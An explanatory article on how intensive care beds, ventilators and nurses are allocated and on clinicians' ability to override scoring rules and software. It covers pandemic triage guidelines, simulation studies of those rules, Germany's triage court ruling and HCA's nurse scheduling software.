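# Overriding AI in intensive care allocation: override rights, override records and the evidence on human oversight

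## How intensive care beds, ventilators and nurses are allocated, and where software enters

An intensive care unit (ICU) is a hospital ward for patients whose organs need continuous monitoring or machine support. A ventilator breathes for someone whose lungs are failing, a dialysis machine does the work of the kidneys, and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, keep the blood pressure up. When beds, machines or staff run short, someone has to make an allocation decision about which patient gets the bed, ventilator or nurse. Clinicians have long used rules and scores to help make these decisions. Software now also gives them predictions and rankings, so hospitals have to decide what happens when a clinician disagrees with it. Overriding a system means deciding against its output. A hospital may let clinicians override the software freely without keeping a usable record of when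 they do. It may also keep excellent records even though its staff almost never notice when the system is wrong.

An intensive care bed is usable only if there is a nurse to staff it. In Britain, the Faculty of Intensive Care Medicine and Intensive Care Society's *Guidelines for the Provision of Intensive Care Services* (2026) set a minimum of one registered nurse per patient at Level 3, the highest level of care, and one nurse per two patients at Level 2. A unit with ten beds and eight bedside nurses can therefore take only eight Level 3 patients. The UK has just under 4,000 adult intensive care beds and runs them at about 81% of capacity. Units need some spare capacity because emergencies arrive unevenly, and admitting the next one promptly requires an empty, staffed bed. The UK has 8.4 intensive care beds per 100,000 people, compared with a European Union average of 15.9. Its hospitals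 cancel at least 465 operations a month because no intensive care bed is free, and the true number is probably higher.

### Who decides

Guidance from the Faculty of Intensive Care Medicine and the Intensive Care Society makes a consultant or other senior specialist responsible for admission and discharge. The duty consultant and the duty nurse in charge jointly make the final decision on the use of beds, and that decision "is not to be over-ridden". This rule was presumably aimed at hospital managers who want to protect an operating list, but it would also cover software. The guidance also recommends that ICU computer systems include decision support tools and connect to approved AI tools.

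Other places divide these decisions differently. In an American surgical unit, the medical director usually has final say, according to *Who gets the last bed in the intensive care unit* (Scully, Goldberg and Sade, 2025). At the Swiss hospital studied in *Association between critical care occupancy and code status decisions during resource scarcity*, the patient, the family and the treating physician discuss admission together. They normally base the decision on expected benefit and the patient's wishes. In a shortage, patients expected to benefit more may get priority.

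In ordinary times, ventilators rarely have a separate queue, because the doctors who run the unit also decide whom to ventilate. Some pandemic plans instead gave that decision to triage officers, clinicians who do not treat the patients concerned and who apply one rule to all of them. Triage means sorting patients by urgency or expected benefit when staff cannot treat everyone at once. In British units, a shift leader with no patients of their own coordinates the nurses on each shift, and the staffing ratios leave room for professional judgement. At HCA, an American hospital chain, scheduling software has led to a dispute over who makes that judgement.

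None of these people decides very consistently. *The ICUPASS Study* (Chacko, Kanna and colleagues, 2026) gave ten invented cases to 83 staff in the English West Midlands, including 47 senior ICU doctors who make admission decisions. A separate panel of eight consultants had sorted the cases into clear admissions, clear refusals and ambiguous ones. For the cases the panel considered clear admissions, the senior doctors' median likelihood of admitting was only 7 out of 10, and the middle half of their answers spanned four points. In one of those cases, the median was 6 and the middle half spanned five points. Any software would be measured against this inconsistent human baseline. The survey tested judgement more than scarcity, since its list of reasons for refusing a patient did not include "no bed". Respondents also said they would admit fewer patients if resources were unlimited, an odd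 result that suggests some of them read the question in an unexpected way.

Research has not established whether scoring tools allocate intensive care beds better or worse than doctors do. In *Applying journey mapping and human-centered design to improve critical care delivery*, staff at an American veterans' hospital blamed much of their own inconsistency on the lack of explicit admission criteria, which suggests that written criteria or a scoring tool could help. But when the US Society of Critical Care Medicine convened a panel of 21 to review the evidence, the panel found too little to recommend for or against using a formal triage tool when beds are short, or to choose between clinicians' judgement and time-based priority (Nates, Sicoutris and Jayaprakash, 2026, *Guidelines for the Allocation of Critical Care Resources to Adults*).

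### Scores, predictions and decision support

The best-known score in intensive care is the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment). It marks six organ systems (lungs, heart and circulation, kidneys, liver, blood clotting and brain) from 0 to 4, with higher marks for worse function. The marks add up to a total between 0 and 24, so very different patients can have the same total. For example, a patient with two organs in complete failure (4 each) and a patient with four in moderate trouble (2 each) both score 8.

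The designers of the SOFA score meant it to describe organ failure, not to predict death (Lobo, Roepke and colleagues, 2025, *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*), but it turned out to track mortality fairly well. One measure of this is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who survived, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect ranking. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* reports 0.77 for the original score and 0.79 for the 2025 version, which means that even the newer version ranks more than one such pair in five wrongly, again counting ties as half.

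Such a number is an estimate of a patient's risk of death, but allocating beds requires knowing who will do better because of the bed. A low-risk patient may recover on an ordinary ward, and a very high-risk patient may die even in intensive care. However accurate the prediction is, somebody still has to add a rule that turns risk into priority.

A decision support system is software that gives a clinician a prediction, ranking, alert or recommendation about a patient. *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units* (Freyer, Mathias and colleagues, 2026) lists 26 such AI products for ICU use. Most read a scan or a heart trace, or warn of a complication in a single patient. The Hypotension Prediction Index, for example, uses the pressure wave in an artery to predict a drop in blood pressure. The product closest to allocation is Pacmed Critical, which predicts readmission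 to the ICU or death within seven days. This prediction is relevant to deciding when to discharge a patient, which affects when a bed becomes free. Systems that would allocate resources across a whole unit were still at the research stage. Purely administrative software, including some tools for discharge planning and resource allocation, would typically not count as a medical device, so a program that helps decide who gets a bed could face less scrutiny than one that reads a chest X-ray.

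In *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, Żerdziński, Janiec and colleagues (2025) pooled 34 systematic reviews and graded each by how close its systems were to routine clinical use. Twenty-nine reviews received the lowest grade, for offline research prototypes. Two had signs of technical integration into hospital systems, three had signs of supervised use by clinicians, and none had evidence of routine, regulated use. They concluded that the evidence does not support using AI to determine triage, escalation of care or the choice of therapy. The reviews also seldom reported calibration, which is whether about 30% of the patients given a 30% risk of death do die. Any cut-off for admission depends on calibration, and a model can rank patients well but still be badly calibrated.

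An overview of reviews will miss recent adoption, because it includes a tool only after one team has published a test of it and another team has reviewed the result. The overview is also consistent with the list of 26 products, since approval lets a company sell a device but doesn't show how many units use it. Kildal (2026), a doctor in Stockholm who builds AI models for intensive care, also writes in *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* that very few such models reach everyday ICU practice. Kildal cites a count of only 86 randomised evaluations of machine learning in all of clinical medicine up to 2024.

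### How much automation each side wanted

Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024), in *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, surveyed 19 data scientists who build AI systems for intensive care and interviewed 61 ICU clinicians who would use them (25 physicians and 36 nurses). The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers, and answer again until enough of them agree. In this study, the threshold was more than 70% agreement after three rounds. There are no percentages for the clinicians because they were interviewed instead.

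The data scientists chose one of four levels for each of six tasks. At level 1, AI adds nothing significant. At level 2, it helps, but humans are always needed. At level 3, it could do the task alone, but human input makes it more reliable. At level 4, it works without human input, and people step in only to troubleshoot.

| Task | Data scientists' choice, final round | Data scientists who thought AI should be used | Clinicians' view in interviews |
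|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring patient data | Level 4 (72.7%) | 92% | Automate, if it needs no constant watching |
| Documenting | Level 3 (90.1%) | 100% | Automate, with a check for errors |
| Analysing medical data | Level 3 (100%) | 92% | Help welcome, clinician free to reject it |
| Prescribing medication or treatment | Level 2 (90.1%) | 92% | Advice welcome, but no system should start a therapy itself |
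| Diagnosis | Level 2 (90.1%) | 53% | Help welcome, clinician keeps the final say |
| Interacting with patients | Level 1 (90.1%) | 0% | No AI |

The percentages are rough, since the paper equates two experts with 18.2%, which fits a group of eleven, not nineteen. In the interviews, some data scientists expected doctors to fear for their status if AI took over diagnosis. The clinicians did not mention this, but worried that software would treat every patient according to the same standard recipe.

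None of the six tasks is allocation. The closest suggestion came from a nurse who wanted AI to set out the long-term prognosis when a team decides whether a therapy still makes sense, and prognosis is one factor in a bed decision. Bienefeld and colleagues also draw advice from the results that applies to allocation. If clinicians are accountable for an unreliable system that they can neither interpret nor control, they advise the hospital to reduce the AI to level 1 or move the accountability elsewhere. If the system is near-perfect, they advise the hospital to consider full automation. They warn against the arrangement in between, where a person signs for outputs they cannot judge. The advice on full automation is hard to apply to beds, because calling a system near-perfect requires a right answer to measure it against, and experienced doctors disagree about what the right answer is.

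### Five ways to lose the decision

A clinician has an override right if they have a recognised power to override the AI without needing permission or being punished. Hospitals can take this right away without announcing that the AI's output is final.

The simplest way to settle an allocation decision in advance is a binding rule. British standards allow discharge from the ICU to a general ward only between 7 a.m. and 9.59 p.m., except in a surge, and require an incident report for any discharge outside those hours. If a consultant thinks at 11 p.m. that a patient is fit for the ward, the decision has in effect already been made. The rule involves no software. It exists because night discharges can harm patients, and it may well be a good one.

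A hospital can also keep the override but require a supervisor's approval to use it. Suppose a scheduling program assigns six nurses to the night shift and the nurse in charge thinks the patients need eight. If adding two more requires a manager's approval, the nurse can only request the override, and the manager decides whether to make it.

The phrase "human in the loop" is used both for a person who must approve what a system proposes and for one who can only stop it. Freyer and colleagues reserve "in the loop" for people who take part in the decision and use "on the loop" for people who oversee it. Discharge software could, for example, mark a patient as ready at noon and by default release the bed at two unless the consultant objects. If she spends those two hours resuscitating someone else, the bed is released without her review.

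Hospitals can also punish doctors for deviating from the software's recommendations. A doctor may be free to keep a patient for another night against the software's recommendation, but find at her annual appraisal that the hospital has counted every such night against her. She will probably keep fewer patients the next year, including some she would have been right to keep. Doctors may not be able to tell whether a hospital is counting overrides to learn from them or to assign blame.

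The last way is to leave too little time to check. The Faculty of Intensive Care Medicine and the Intensive Care Society say one ICU patient may require more than 200 clinical decisions a day, which makes over 2,000 in a ten-bed unit. A doctor with three referrals at four in the morning, a ranked list on the screen and two minutes to spare will be tempted to take the name at the top. Haste encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Proper checking also adds work, and one nurse told Bienefeld and colleagues that having to watch over the AI as well was "more like a double effort". Better software may not solve this, because as a system improves, people have less reason to check it and less practice at the skill they would need to catch its rare mistakes. Anyone who reads a written policy can find a binding rule or a permission step in it,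 but they can't tell from it that nobody has time to use the rights it grants.

### The patient who loses the bed

There is a strong argument for letting a doctor override software that recommends a vasopressor dose she thinks is too high. She can give less, watch the blood pressure, and adjust the dose again if she was wrong. The risk falls on the patient she is treating, and she probably has more information about that patient than the software does.

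If the software ranks patient B above patient A for the last bed and the clinician gives it to A, B still needs intensive care but has to go without it. B may be on another floor or in another hospital, and may have no one present to speak for them when the decision is made. The clinician may not be able to reverse the decision an hour later, because by then A is on a ventilator.

Scully and colleagues discuss an invented but typical case. Two cancer patients are due for major surgery, and each will need an ICU bed afterwards. Two beds were free until 4:30 a.m., when a trauma patient took one. The patients' surgeons have discussed it, and neither will give way. Scully argues for a frail 70-year-old woman. Her son, a surgeon, cleared his schedule and flew in to support her, so his own patients might lose their slots if her operation moved. Goldberg dismisses that as irrelevant and argues for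 a 55-year-old man who speaks little English, had no insurance, and would find a postponement much harder to cope with. Delay does harm in either case, and Scully cites research in which patients whose operations had been cancelled later had more complications. In summing up, Sade concedes that the director might as well decide by flipping a coin.

Each surgeon in this story knows one patient very well, which is a large part of why they are stuck. That knowledge can justify overriding a drug dose, but it makes the surgeon partial when deciding who gets the bed. The software's ranking should not automatically stand, because a surgeon may know something decisive that it missed, such as a treatment window about to close. But whoever overrides the ranking needs to have looked at both patients, which a bedside doctor often has not done.

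Scully cites ethicists who object to framing allocation as a contest for the "last bed" and want doctors to assess each patient on their own merits. That works as long as staff can find another bed. *Admission to intensive care* allows a hospital to refuse a patient for lack of resources only after it has exhausted, and documented, all reasonable efforts to find more. Staff can also free a bed by moving the patient already in it. Worcestershire Acute NHS Trust, an English hospital group, acknowledges in its ICU policy that discharging patients out of hours may harm them, and that staff usually do so to make room for a new patient. British standards require a clear record of the decision whenever a unit turns down a referral, but there is no such record for a patient whose ward doctors heard that the unit was full and never referred them.

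## Pandemic triage rules that took ventilator decisions from bedside doctors

Crisis standards of care are rules that a state or hospital activates when it can no longer treat everyone as it normally would. Some of the rules that American hospitals had ready for COVID-19 took the decision about who gets a ventilator away from the bedside doctor. They were written documents, not AI, and a nurse could have worked out most of the scores by hand. They are relevant here because the people who wrote them had to state who applies the formula and what the treating doctor can still do about the result, details that a software designer can leave vague.

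The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015) forecast that in a flu pandemic like that of 1918, some 18,600 flu patients would need a ventilator in the worst week. New York had 8,991 ventilators, of which about 2,800 would be free on a normal day, counting a state stockpile. The Task Force thought the forecast was probably too high but still expected a serious shortage. Buying more machines would not have solved it, because the state lacked the staff to run them. The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021), a model policy for hospitals from a year into the COVID-19 pandemic, covers intensive care beds as well as ventilators.

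### How the decision left the bedside

Neither document applied in ordinary times. New York's guideline took effect only when the state activated it for all hospitals at once, after they had postponed elective surgery and assigned more patients to each member of staff. A hospital could use the Pittsburgh policy only if it was overwhelmed, or about to be, and had tried and failed to send patients elsewhere in the region. Intensive care doctors could therefore lose their say in ventilator decisions from one day to the next.

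Once the rules were active, they covered everyone who needed a ventilator, including car-crash victims and surgical patients. The treating doctor examined the patient and passed the findings to a triage officer, who made the decision. New York let each hospital use a committee instead of a single officer. Neither was to have contact with the patients, and hospitals were supposed to hide patients' identities from them.

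Pittsburgh's triage officer, normally an intensive care or emergency physician working shifts of up to 13 hours, assesses all the patients, talks to their doctors and sometimes tells the family the decision. The officer should score a new patient within 90 minutes, and staff can ventilate the patient in the meantime. But the University of Pittsburgh tells triage officers not to use any principle that is not in its policy document. Like the bedside doctor, the officer therefore has little discretion, and the document's rules in effect determine who gets a ventilator.

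### One patient under New York's cut-offs

New York's rule for adults has three steps. First, the treating doctor checks for conditions that kill almost at once even with full treatment, such as a cardiac arrest that does not respond to resuscitation. Patients with such a condition get no ventilator during a shortage. Second, for everyone else, the triage officer converts the SOFA score, which adds up the failure of six organ systems, into a colour code. Third, staff recalculate the score after 48 and 120 hours, then every 48 hours.

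| Time on ventilator | Red (highest priority) | Yellow (if ventilators remain) | Blue (no ventilator) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 or less, or only one organ failing | 8 to 11 | Above 11 |
| 48 hours | 11 or less, and lower than at the start | 7 or less, unchanged | Above 11, or 8 to 11 and unchanged |
| 120 hours | 7 or less, and down by 3 or more | 7 or less, and down by less than 3 | Above 11, or 7 or less and unchanged |

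A fourth colour, green, is for patients who do not need a ventilator.

A hypothetical 60-year-old woman with pneumonia scores 3 for her lungs, 3 for blood pressure because she needs a low dose of a vasopressor, 2 for her kidneys and 1 for mild confusion. Her total of 9 puts her in the yellow category, and she gets a ventilator because no red patient is waiting.

Two days later, only her creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, has changed. It has fallen from 2.4 to 2.0 milligrams per decilitre. The band for 2 points runs from 2.0 to 3.4, so her total is still 9. An unchanged score of 9 puts her in the blue category, and staff can take her ventilator if a red patient needs one. If the laboratory had reported 1.9, she would have scored 8, which counts as an improvement. That would have put her in the red category, where nobody could have taken her ventilator.

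A tenth of a milligram has moved her from the bottom category to the top one. The Task Force's chart makes a single point decisive at reassessment, even though the Task Force warned that a patient scoring 5 is not at lower risk than one scoring 6 and forbade triage officers to rank patients within a colour category.

Suppose she did get the 1.9 and kept the ventilator, and her score after 120 hours is still 8. The chart gives no colour for scores from 8 to 11 at that stage, so someone at the hospital would have to choose one, probably in the middle of the emergency.

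When several red patients need one ventilator, the triage officer draws lots. If a red patient is waiting and no ventilator is free, the officer draws lots among the blue patients to decide who loses theirs. If there are no blue patients, the officer draws lots among the yellow ones. When a child and an adult have equal chances, the child goes first.

The clinicians who advised New York had considered a harsher scheme, which could take a ventilator from a stable or even improving patient and give it to a new patient with a better outlook. They rejected it partly because they expected doctors to refuse to carry it out. Their rule instead gave each patient a fixed trial on the ventilator and judged them on their own progress.

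### Points for more than survival

The University of Pittsburgh uses a different score, in which fewer points mean higher priority. A patient gets 1 to 4 points for the risk of dying in hospital, in steps of 25 percentage points, and 4 more if doctors expect death within a year from an end-stage illness. Frontline essential workers have a point taken off, and so do people from the most deprived neighbourhoods. If two patients tie and their ages differ significantly, the younger one goes first. Otherwise, the choice is random. Twice a day, hospital leaders and triage officers decide which scores qualify for intensive care, based on how many beds they have and how many patients they expect.

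Suppose that a bus driver from a poor neighbourhood has a 60% risk of dying, and a retired accountant from a rich one has a 30% risk. The driver gets 3 points for risk but loses 2 for doing frontline work and living in a poor neighbourhood. That leaves the driver with 1 point to the accountant's 2, so the driver goes first despite being twice as likely to die. The stated reasons for the deductions are that frontline workers accepted a risk of infection for everyone's benefit, and that poor patients tend to arrive sicker because of lifelong disadvantages. Other people will disagree, and a more accurate prediction of survival would not settle the argument.

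The policy also lets hospitals sort patients into three broad groups instead of using the exact score. The driver and the accountant would then both be in the top group, and the choice between them might depend on age. Two hospitals that adopted the same policy could therefore give the ventilator to different people.

New York's Task Force thought it unacceptable for a patient to lose a ventilator in one hospital while a similar patient in the next hospital kept one. But the guideline was voluntary and hospitals were drafting their own policies, so two hospitals under the same state guidance did not have to adopt the same rules.

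### What the treating doctor could still change

New York's treating doctors still controlled the facts that went into the score. They decided whether a patient met the exclusion criteria, the last of which covers any other condition that kills almost immediately. They also assessed consciousness, which requires some judgement, and their treatment directly affected the score. Raising a patient's dose of noradrenaline, a common vasopressor, above 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute adds a point. A doctor who knew the cut-offs could be tempted to keep the dose just below that level, and the triage officer, who never saw the patient, would have had trouble noticing.

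New York gave doctors much more say in the triage of children, because it based a child's colour on the treating doctor's clinical judgement and not on SOFA. The triage officer still assigned the colour.

A doctor who thought the result was wrong could only appeal. The Task Force limited individual appeals to procedural errors, such as withdrawing a ventilator without considering all the relevant criteria. It worried that broader appeals would take too long, and that doctors would feel obliged to challenge every withdrawal because their job is to fight for their patients. A retrospective review of all cases would look for departures from the guideline.

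The University of Pittsburgh treats initial decisions in much the same way. A doctor or family can object only that the triage team miscalculated the score or misused a tiebreaker, so a doctor who believes the score missed something important about a new patient has no way to act on that belief. A decision to take a ventilator away gets a fuller hearing from an independent committee of at least three people, who decide by majority vote, but even there no one can argue that the formula is unfair.

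Under the Pittsburgh rules, the triage team keeps a database of priority levels and equipment. If the hospital colour-codes priority levels, the team also marks the patient's colour on the chart. It reports its decisions to hospital leaders every day, with supporting documents. A separate team periodically checks the results for disparities by race, income and disability.

New York's plan also depended on records, because reviewers cannot check unrecorded cases. But the Task Force cited a warning in Indiana's plan that careful record-keeping might be impossible during a shortage, and that saving lives should come before paperwork.

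Pittsburgh's records would show what the triage team did, but the policy does not require anyone to record the treating doctor's disagreement. If a doctor thought a decision was wrong but had no grounds for appeal, the objection would probably go unrecorded. A hospital could not later count how often its bedside doctors had objected to the formula, or find out how often they had been right.

### Consistency and conflicting duties

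The Task Force had good reasons for not leaving these decisions to bedside doctors. Doctors would have made different choices, and the range of answers from senior intensive care doctors in the West Midlands survey suggests that the differences would have been large. A triage officer applies one standard to everyone and knows how many ventilators are left. The treating doctor can keep advocating for their patient without having to choose between that patient and a stranger. This solves the problem of the surgeons with one free bed, each of whom knew only their own patient well.

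The Task Force also hoped to spare doctors some distress and legal risk. Some clinicians who worked through the aftermath of Hurricane Katrina had been accused of crimes. But the guideline gave doctors no immunity, so a doctor who followed it could still have been taken to court. The Task Force had to ask the legislature for immunity.

Some of the distress would have passed to the triage officers. *Clinicians grapple with decisions in crisis-care simulation* (UW Medicine, 2022) describes interviews with 41 members of triage teams in Washington State who had taken part in simulations. The researchers found considerable moral distress, even though no real patient's treatment depended on the teams' choices. The interviews also helped to shape the Washington State Department of Health's *Triage Teams Operational Guidebook* (2022).

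Washington's simulations also tested how well triage teams predicted survival. In 11 sessions between December 2020 and February 2021, teams reviewed a median of 23 cases each, with limited information about each patient. Their predictions matched the actual outcomes in a median of 71% of cases. Agreement between teams was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.53, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Large disagreements lower the score more than small ones.

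The 71% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the patients survived. If 70% did, a team could have scored almost as well by predicting survival every time. No bedside doctors judged the same cases, so we can't tell from this result whether moving the decision made it more accurate. A kappa of 0.53 means that a patient's priority still depended partly on which team was on duty, which is the problem triage teams are supposed to solve.

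The teams spent a median of 102 seconds on each case. In a separate test, collecting the data from electronic records took nearly four minutes per patient. At those rates, one person preparing 23 cases and a team deciding them would need about two hours in total. That is acceptable for a daily review but less acceptable for a patient who needs a ventilator immediately, which is presumably why Pittsburgh allows temporary ventilation before triage.

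Hospitals have occasionally had to ration intensive care. When Superstorm Sandy hit New York in 2012, Bellevue Hospital expected to lose power within two hours. It set up a triage committee, adapted a Canadian pandemic plan, and had to choose which six intensive care patients would get electricity from a backup generator.

### Who the scores put at a disadvantage

A triage formula treats patients equally only if its errors are spread evenly across groups. The University of Pittsburgh came to oppose using the SOFA score because the score predicted COVID-19 deaths poorly and was miscalibrated for Black patients. Existing risk scores overestimated Black patients' risk of dying compared with white patients', so a Black patient could lose priority to a white patient whose real chances were no better. In its policy, the university suggests using LAPS2 instead, which it considers more accurate and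 better calibrated.

Disabled people also objected. In April 2020, the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020) complained to the state that its guideline would disqualify many people for underlying conditions that worsen symptoms and slow recovery, and argued that this broke federal disability law.

Under New York's rule, people who live permanently on a ventilator could keep it at home or in a nursing home, but if they went to hospital, they could lose the ventilator they had arrived with. The Task Force thought exempting them would be unfair to other patients, though one member voiced concern. Pittsburgh's rules forbid staff to take these ventilators for anyone else.

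### New York's rule on 884 patients

New York wrote its rule for influenza, and COVID-19 turned out to be a slower disease. Walsh, Pradhan and colleagues applied the rule retrospectively to 884 COVID-19 patients from one New York hospital system (*How Common SOFA and Ventilator Time Trial Criteria Would Have Performed*, 2022). All had received ventilators in the spring and early summer of 2020, so the researchers knew who had survived with one.

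The rule would have refused or withdrawn the ventilator in 742 cases (84%) within 11 days. Of these patients, 280 had survived. Only 65 of the 360 survivors would have survived under the rule.

The rule's choices also got worse over time. Of the patients it refused at the start, 26% had survived in reality. The figure was 34% for patients it took off the ventilator after two days, 46% after five days and 69% after seven, so by day seven it was mostly removing people who would have lived. The typical patient needed a ventilator for about ten days, but the rule required improvement after two. When Walsh and colleagues moved the first reassessment from day two to day five, the number of simulated survivors rose by 49%.

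The simulation was harsher than the real rule would have been. It took ventilators from all blue patients at once, even if no one else needed them, and assumed that those patients all died. It filled the gap at 120 hours by treating any score above 7 as blue. It did not count the people the freed ventilators might have saved, so it cannot show whether the rule would have increased deaths overall.

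The researchers found no significant difference by race in who lost a ventilator. That is mildly reassuring, but a rule that takes ventilators from 84% of patients leaves little room for one group to do worse than another. The finding also does not resolve the concern about calibration, because the same score could still mean a better chance of survival for a Black patient than for a white one.

Another team had earlier tested the rule on about 40,000 ordinary ventilated patients from 2014 and 2015. After two days it marked fewer than 5% of them for removal from the ventilator, compared with 60% of the COVID-19 patients. A rule can therefore be much harsher for one disease than its results in other patients suggest, and the people applying it may not find out until they have used it.

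New York never had to test the guideline on a large scale. Walsh and colleagues know of only one documented case of ventilator rationing under its exclusion criteria in New York City during the first wave.

### Ventilator rules learned from data

A computer can also search for a better triage rule. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage*, Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2021) chose decision trees, short series of yes-or-no questions such as "is the SOFA score 10 or more?", because they wanted a rule that staff could still read and argue about. They applied machine learning to allocation itself, but only in simulation.

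The study used the records of 807 ventilated COVID-19 patients from hospitals in the Bronx. Its model, a Markov decision process, defines each patient's state by the SOFA score and whether it is rising or falling. The model takes the probability of moving from each state to the next from the records. At the start, after 48 hours and after 120 hours, the rule determines whether the patient gets or keeps a ventilator, or is excluded.

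The researchers then assigned every outcome a penalty, 1 for survival and 100 for death. Each further stage on the ventilator multiplies the penalty by 1.1, to represent other patients' need for it. If the rule has excluded the patient, the penalty for survival is multiplied by 1.5 and the penalty for death is divided by 1.5. A death after exclusion at the start therefore has a penalty of about 67, and a death after the longest stay on a ventilator has a penalty of 121. The researchers chose these numbers themselves, though they report that the results stayed stable over a wide range of values.

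The algorithm works backwards from the last decision. For each state *s* and action *a*, it calculates

expected cost(*s*, *a*) = Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × V(*s′*)

where *s′* is a state that could come next, P is its probability and V is its cost. It picks the tree with the lowest total cost across all states, uses the resulting costs as V for the decision before, and repeats this until it reaches the start.

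To compare the rules, the researchers simulated a shortage with 180 ventilators, in which 99% of excluded patients died. The hospitals never actually ran out of ventilators, but 543 of the 807 patients still died.

| Rule | Average deaths | Deaths caused by the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 585.3 | 42.3 |
| New York's guideline | 582.9 | 39.9 |
| Learned tree, SOFA only | 574.1 | 31.1 |
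| Best rule without the tree restriction | 568.5 | 25.5 |

The tree prevented about a fifth of the extra deaths that occurred under New York's rule. It did so by excluding fewer patients, only those who scored 11 or more at the start or 10 or more later. The woman whose score stayed at 9 would have kept her ventilator. Adding age made the tree worse, because it then excluded more patients who would have lived. Adding other illnesses and demographic data did not clearly improve it. The rule that was not restricted to a tree saved a few more lives, but the researchers did not consider it interpretable.

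The worst result for New York's rule is that all its scoring, reassessment and removal saved only two to three more lives among 807 patients than first come, first served. Grand-Clément and colleagues conclude that with so little benefit there may be no ethical justification for taking a patient off a ventilator. That seems right, because a rule that overrides the treating doctor and withdraws a working treatment needs a bigger advantage than this one had.

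The tree's advantage may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers tested it by resampling the same 807 patients used to build it. It could also perform differently in a hospital with different patients, as New York's own rule did. In the Bronx, more than 40% of the patients the rule excluded at the start would have survived with a ventilator, compared with 33% of all patients, so a lottery would have chosen better. In the hospitals that Walsh and colleagues studied, the same cut-off did better than a lottery, since 26% of the excluded patients had survived, compared with 41% overall. Both groups fell ill in the same city in the same months, but the Bronx patients had much lower scores when they went on the ventilator, averaging 3.7 against 7.4, which may explain part of the difference.

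### Germany's statute and the doctors' complaint

American triage rules were mostly guidance, but in 2022 Germany wrote its rule into a federal statute, as section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. Doctors allocating scarce intensive care had to go by the patient's short-term chance of survival and could not consider age, gender or disability, osna.fm reports. Two intensive care doctors had to agree on each decision and document it. The statute left doctors more discretion than New York's guideline did, because they still judged the chance of survival themselves.

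Some doctors thought the statute left them too little room. Two emergency and intensive care physicians from Bremerhaven were among those who challenged it in the Federal Constitutional Court, according to *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025), a press release from the regional medical chamber, Ärztekammer Bremen. The court ruled in their favour by six votes to two on 23 September 2025 and published the decision on 4 November.

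The court's operative text, published in the official gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, as *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), declares section 5c void because it is incompatible with Article 12(1) of the constitution, which protects the freedom to practise an occupation. The Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) accordingly summarises the case as a violation of health care workers' occupational freedom. A reader could easily conclude that the court found the rule too intrusive, or gave doctors a constitutional right to make triage decisions as they see fit.

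A law may in principle restrict doctors' professional freedom through triage rules, but only if the legislature has the power to pass it, the law firm Heuking explains in *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025). Germany's federal parliament lacked that power. It can legislate against the spread of infectious diseases, but the Federal Constitutional Court saw triage as a way of dealing with a pandemic's consequences. The restriction therefore violated doctors' freedom. This objection would not have applied if a German state had passed the same rule.

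Heuking notes that section 5c can no longer bind doctors when they allocate care in a disaster. The immediate effect was the same as if doctors had won on the substance, but they regained the decision because the wrong parliament had passed the rule. The court did not consider whether the survival criterion was a good one. A hospital that wants to make an allocation rule binding, on paper or in software, must also first establish that it has the authority to bind its doctors.

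The ruling also removed the ban on discrimination that came with the criterion. In a press release, *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zu Triage-Regelungen ist ein fatales Signal* (2025), the German disability council (Deutscher Behindertenrat) warned that disabled people once again had to fear discrimination in a crisis, and that their protection might depend on where they live. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal and state disability commissioners urged the states to agree quickly on uniform rules. If the states do so, German doctors could again lose the decision, this time to legislatures with the authority to regulate it.

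## HCA's nurse scheduling software and the dispute over who decides

Hospitals hardly ever used their pandemic rules for ventilators, but HCA Healthcare, the largest for-profit hospital chain in the United States, uses software every day to allocate nurses. The program, called Timpani, draws up nurses' shifts. It does not choose between patients, but when a shift has too few nurses, either an intensive care bed stays empty or some patients get less of a nurse's time.

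### How Timpani produces a schedule

HCA began working with Palantir, a data-analysis company known for its work for American defence and intelligence agencies, in January 2023. HCA says that Palantir supplied a software platform and engineers, while HCA's own clinical and nursing leaders led the design, according to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026). Mangesh Patil, HCA's chief analytics officer, said in Becker's Hospital Review's *The ‘immediate value’ of AI at HCA* that the company chose the project because its nursing leaders, when asked, named staffing and scheduling as their biggest challenge.

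Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses' schedules* describes the process as HCA presented it in 2023. Each nurse has a profile with the roles they can fill and the shifts they prefer. Timpani combines these profiles with a forecast of patient numbers 30 days ahead and generates a schedule, which a manager reviews. Nurses can request changes and swap shifts through the app. AFSC (2026), a Quaker campaign group, lists a "Day-of Assignment Workflow" at HCA among Palantir's hospital products, so HCA may also use the software on the day of the shift.

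In 2023, HCA aimed to have its scheduling software, Timpani, in 40 hospitals by the following March. The American Medical Association's *How HCA Healthcare uses scale to improve patient care* later put the number at nearly 80, and by November 2026 HCA was reporting more than 130. Google's *Can AI save nurses millions of hours of paperwork?* gives the chain's total as 190 hospitals, so about two-thirds now use Timpani.

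It is unclear how much of Timpani is AI. The American Medical Association calls it AI-driven, but HCA Healthcare describes a "rules-based logic algorithm". Both could be accurate if a statistical model forecasts patient demand and fixed rules then assign nurses to meet it. The difference matters little to someone who wants to override the result, because fixed rules can also be binding, as New York's ventilator chart was for doctors.

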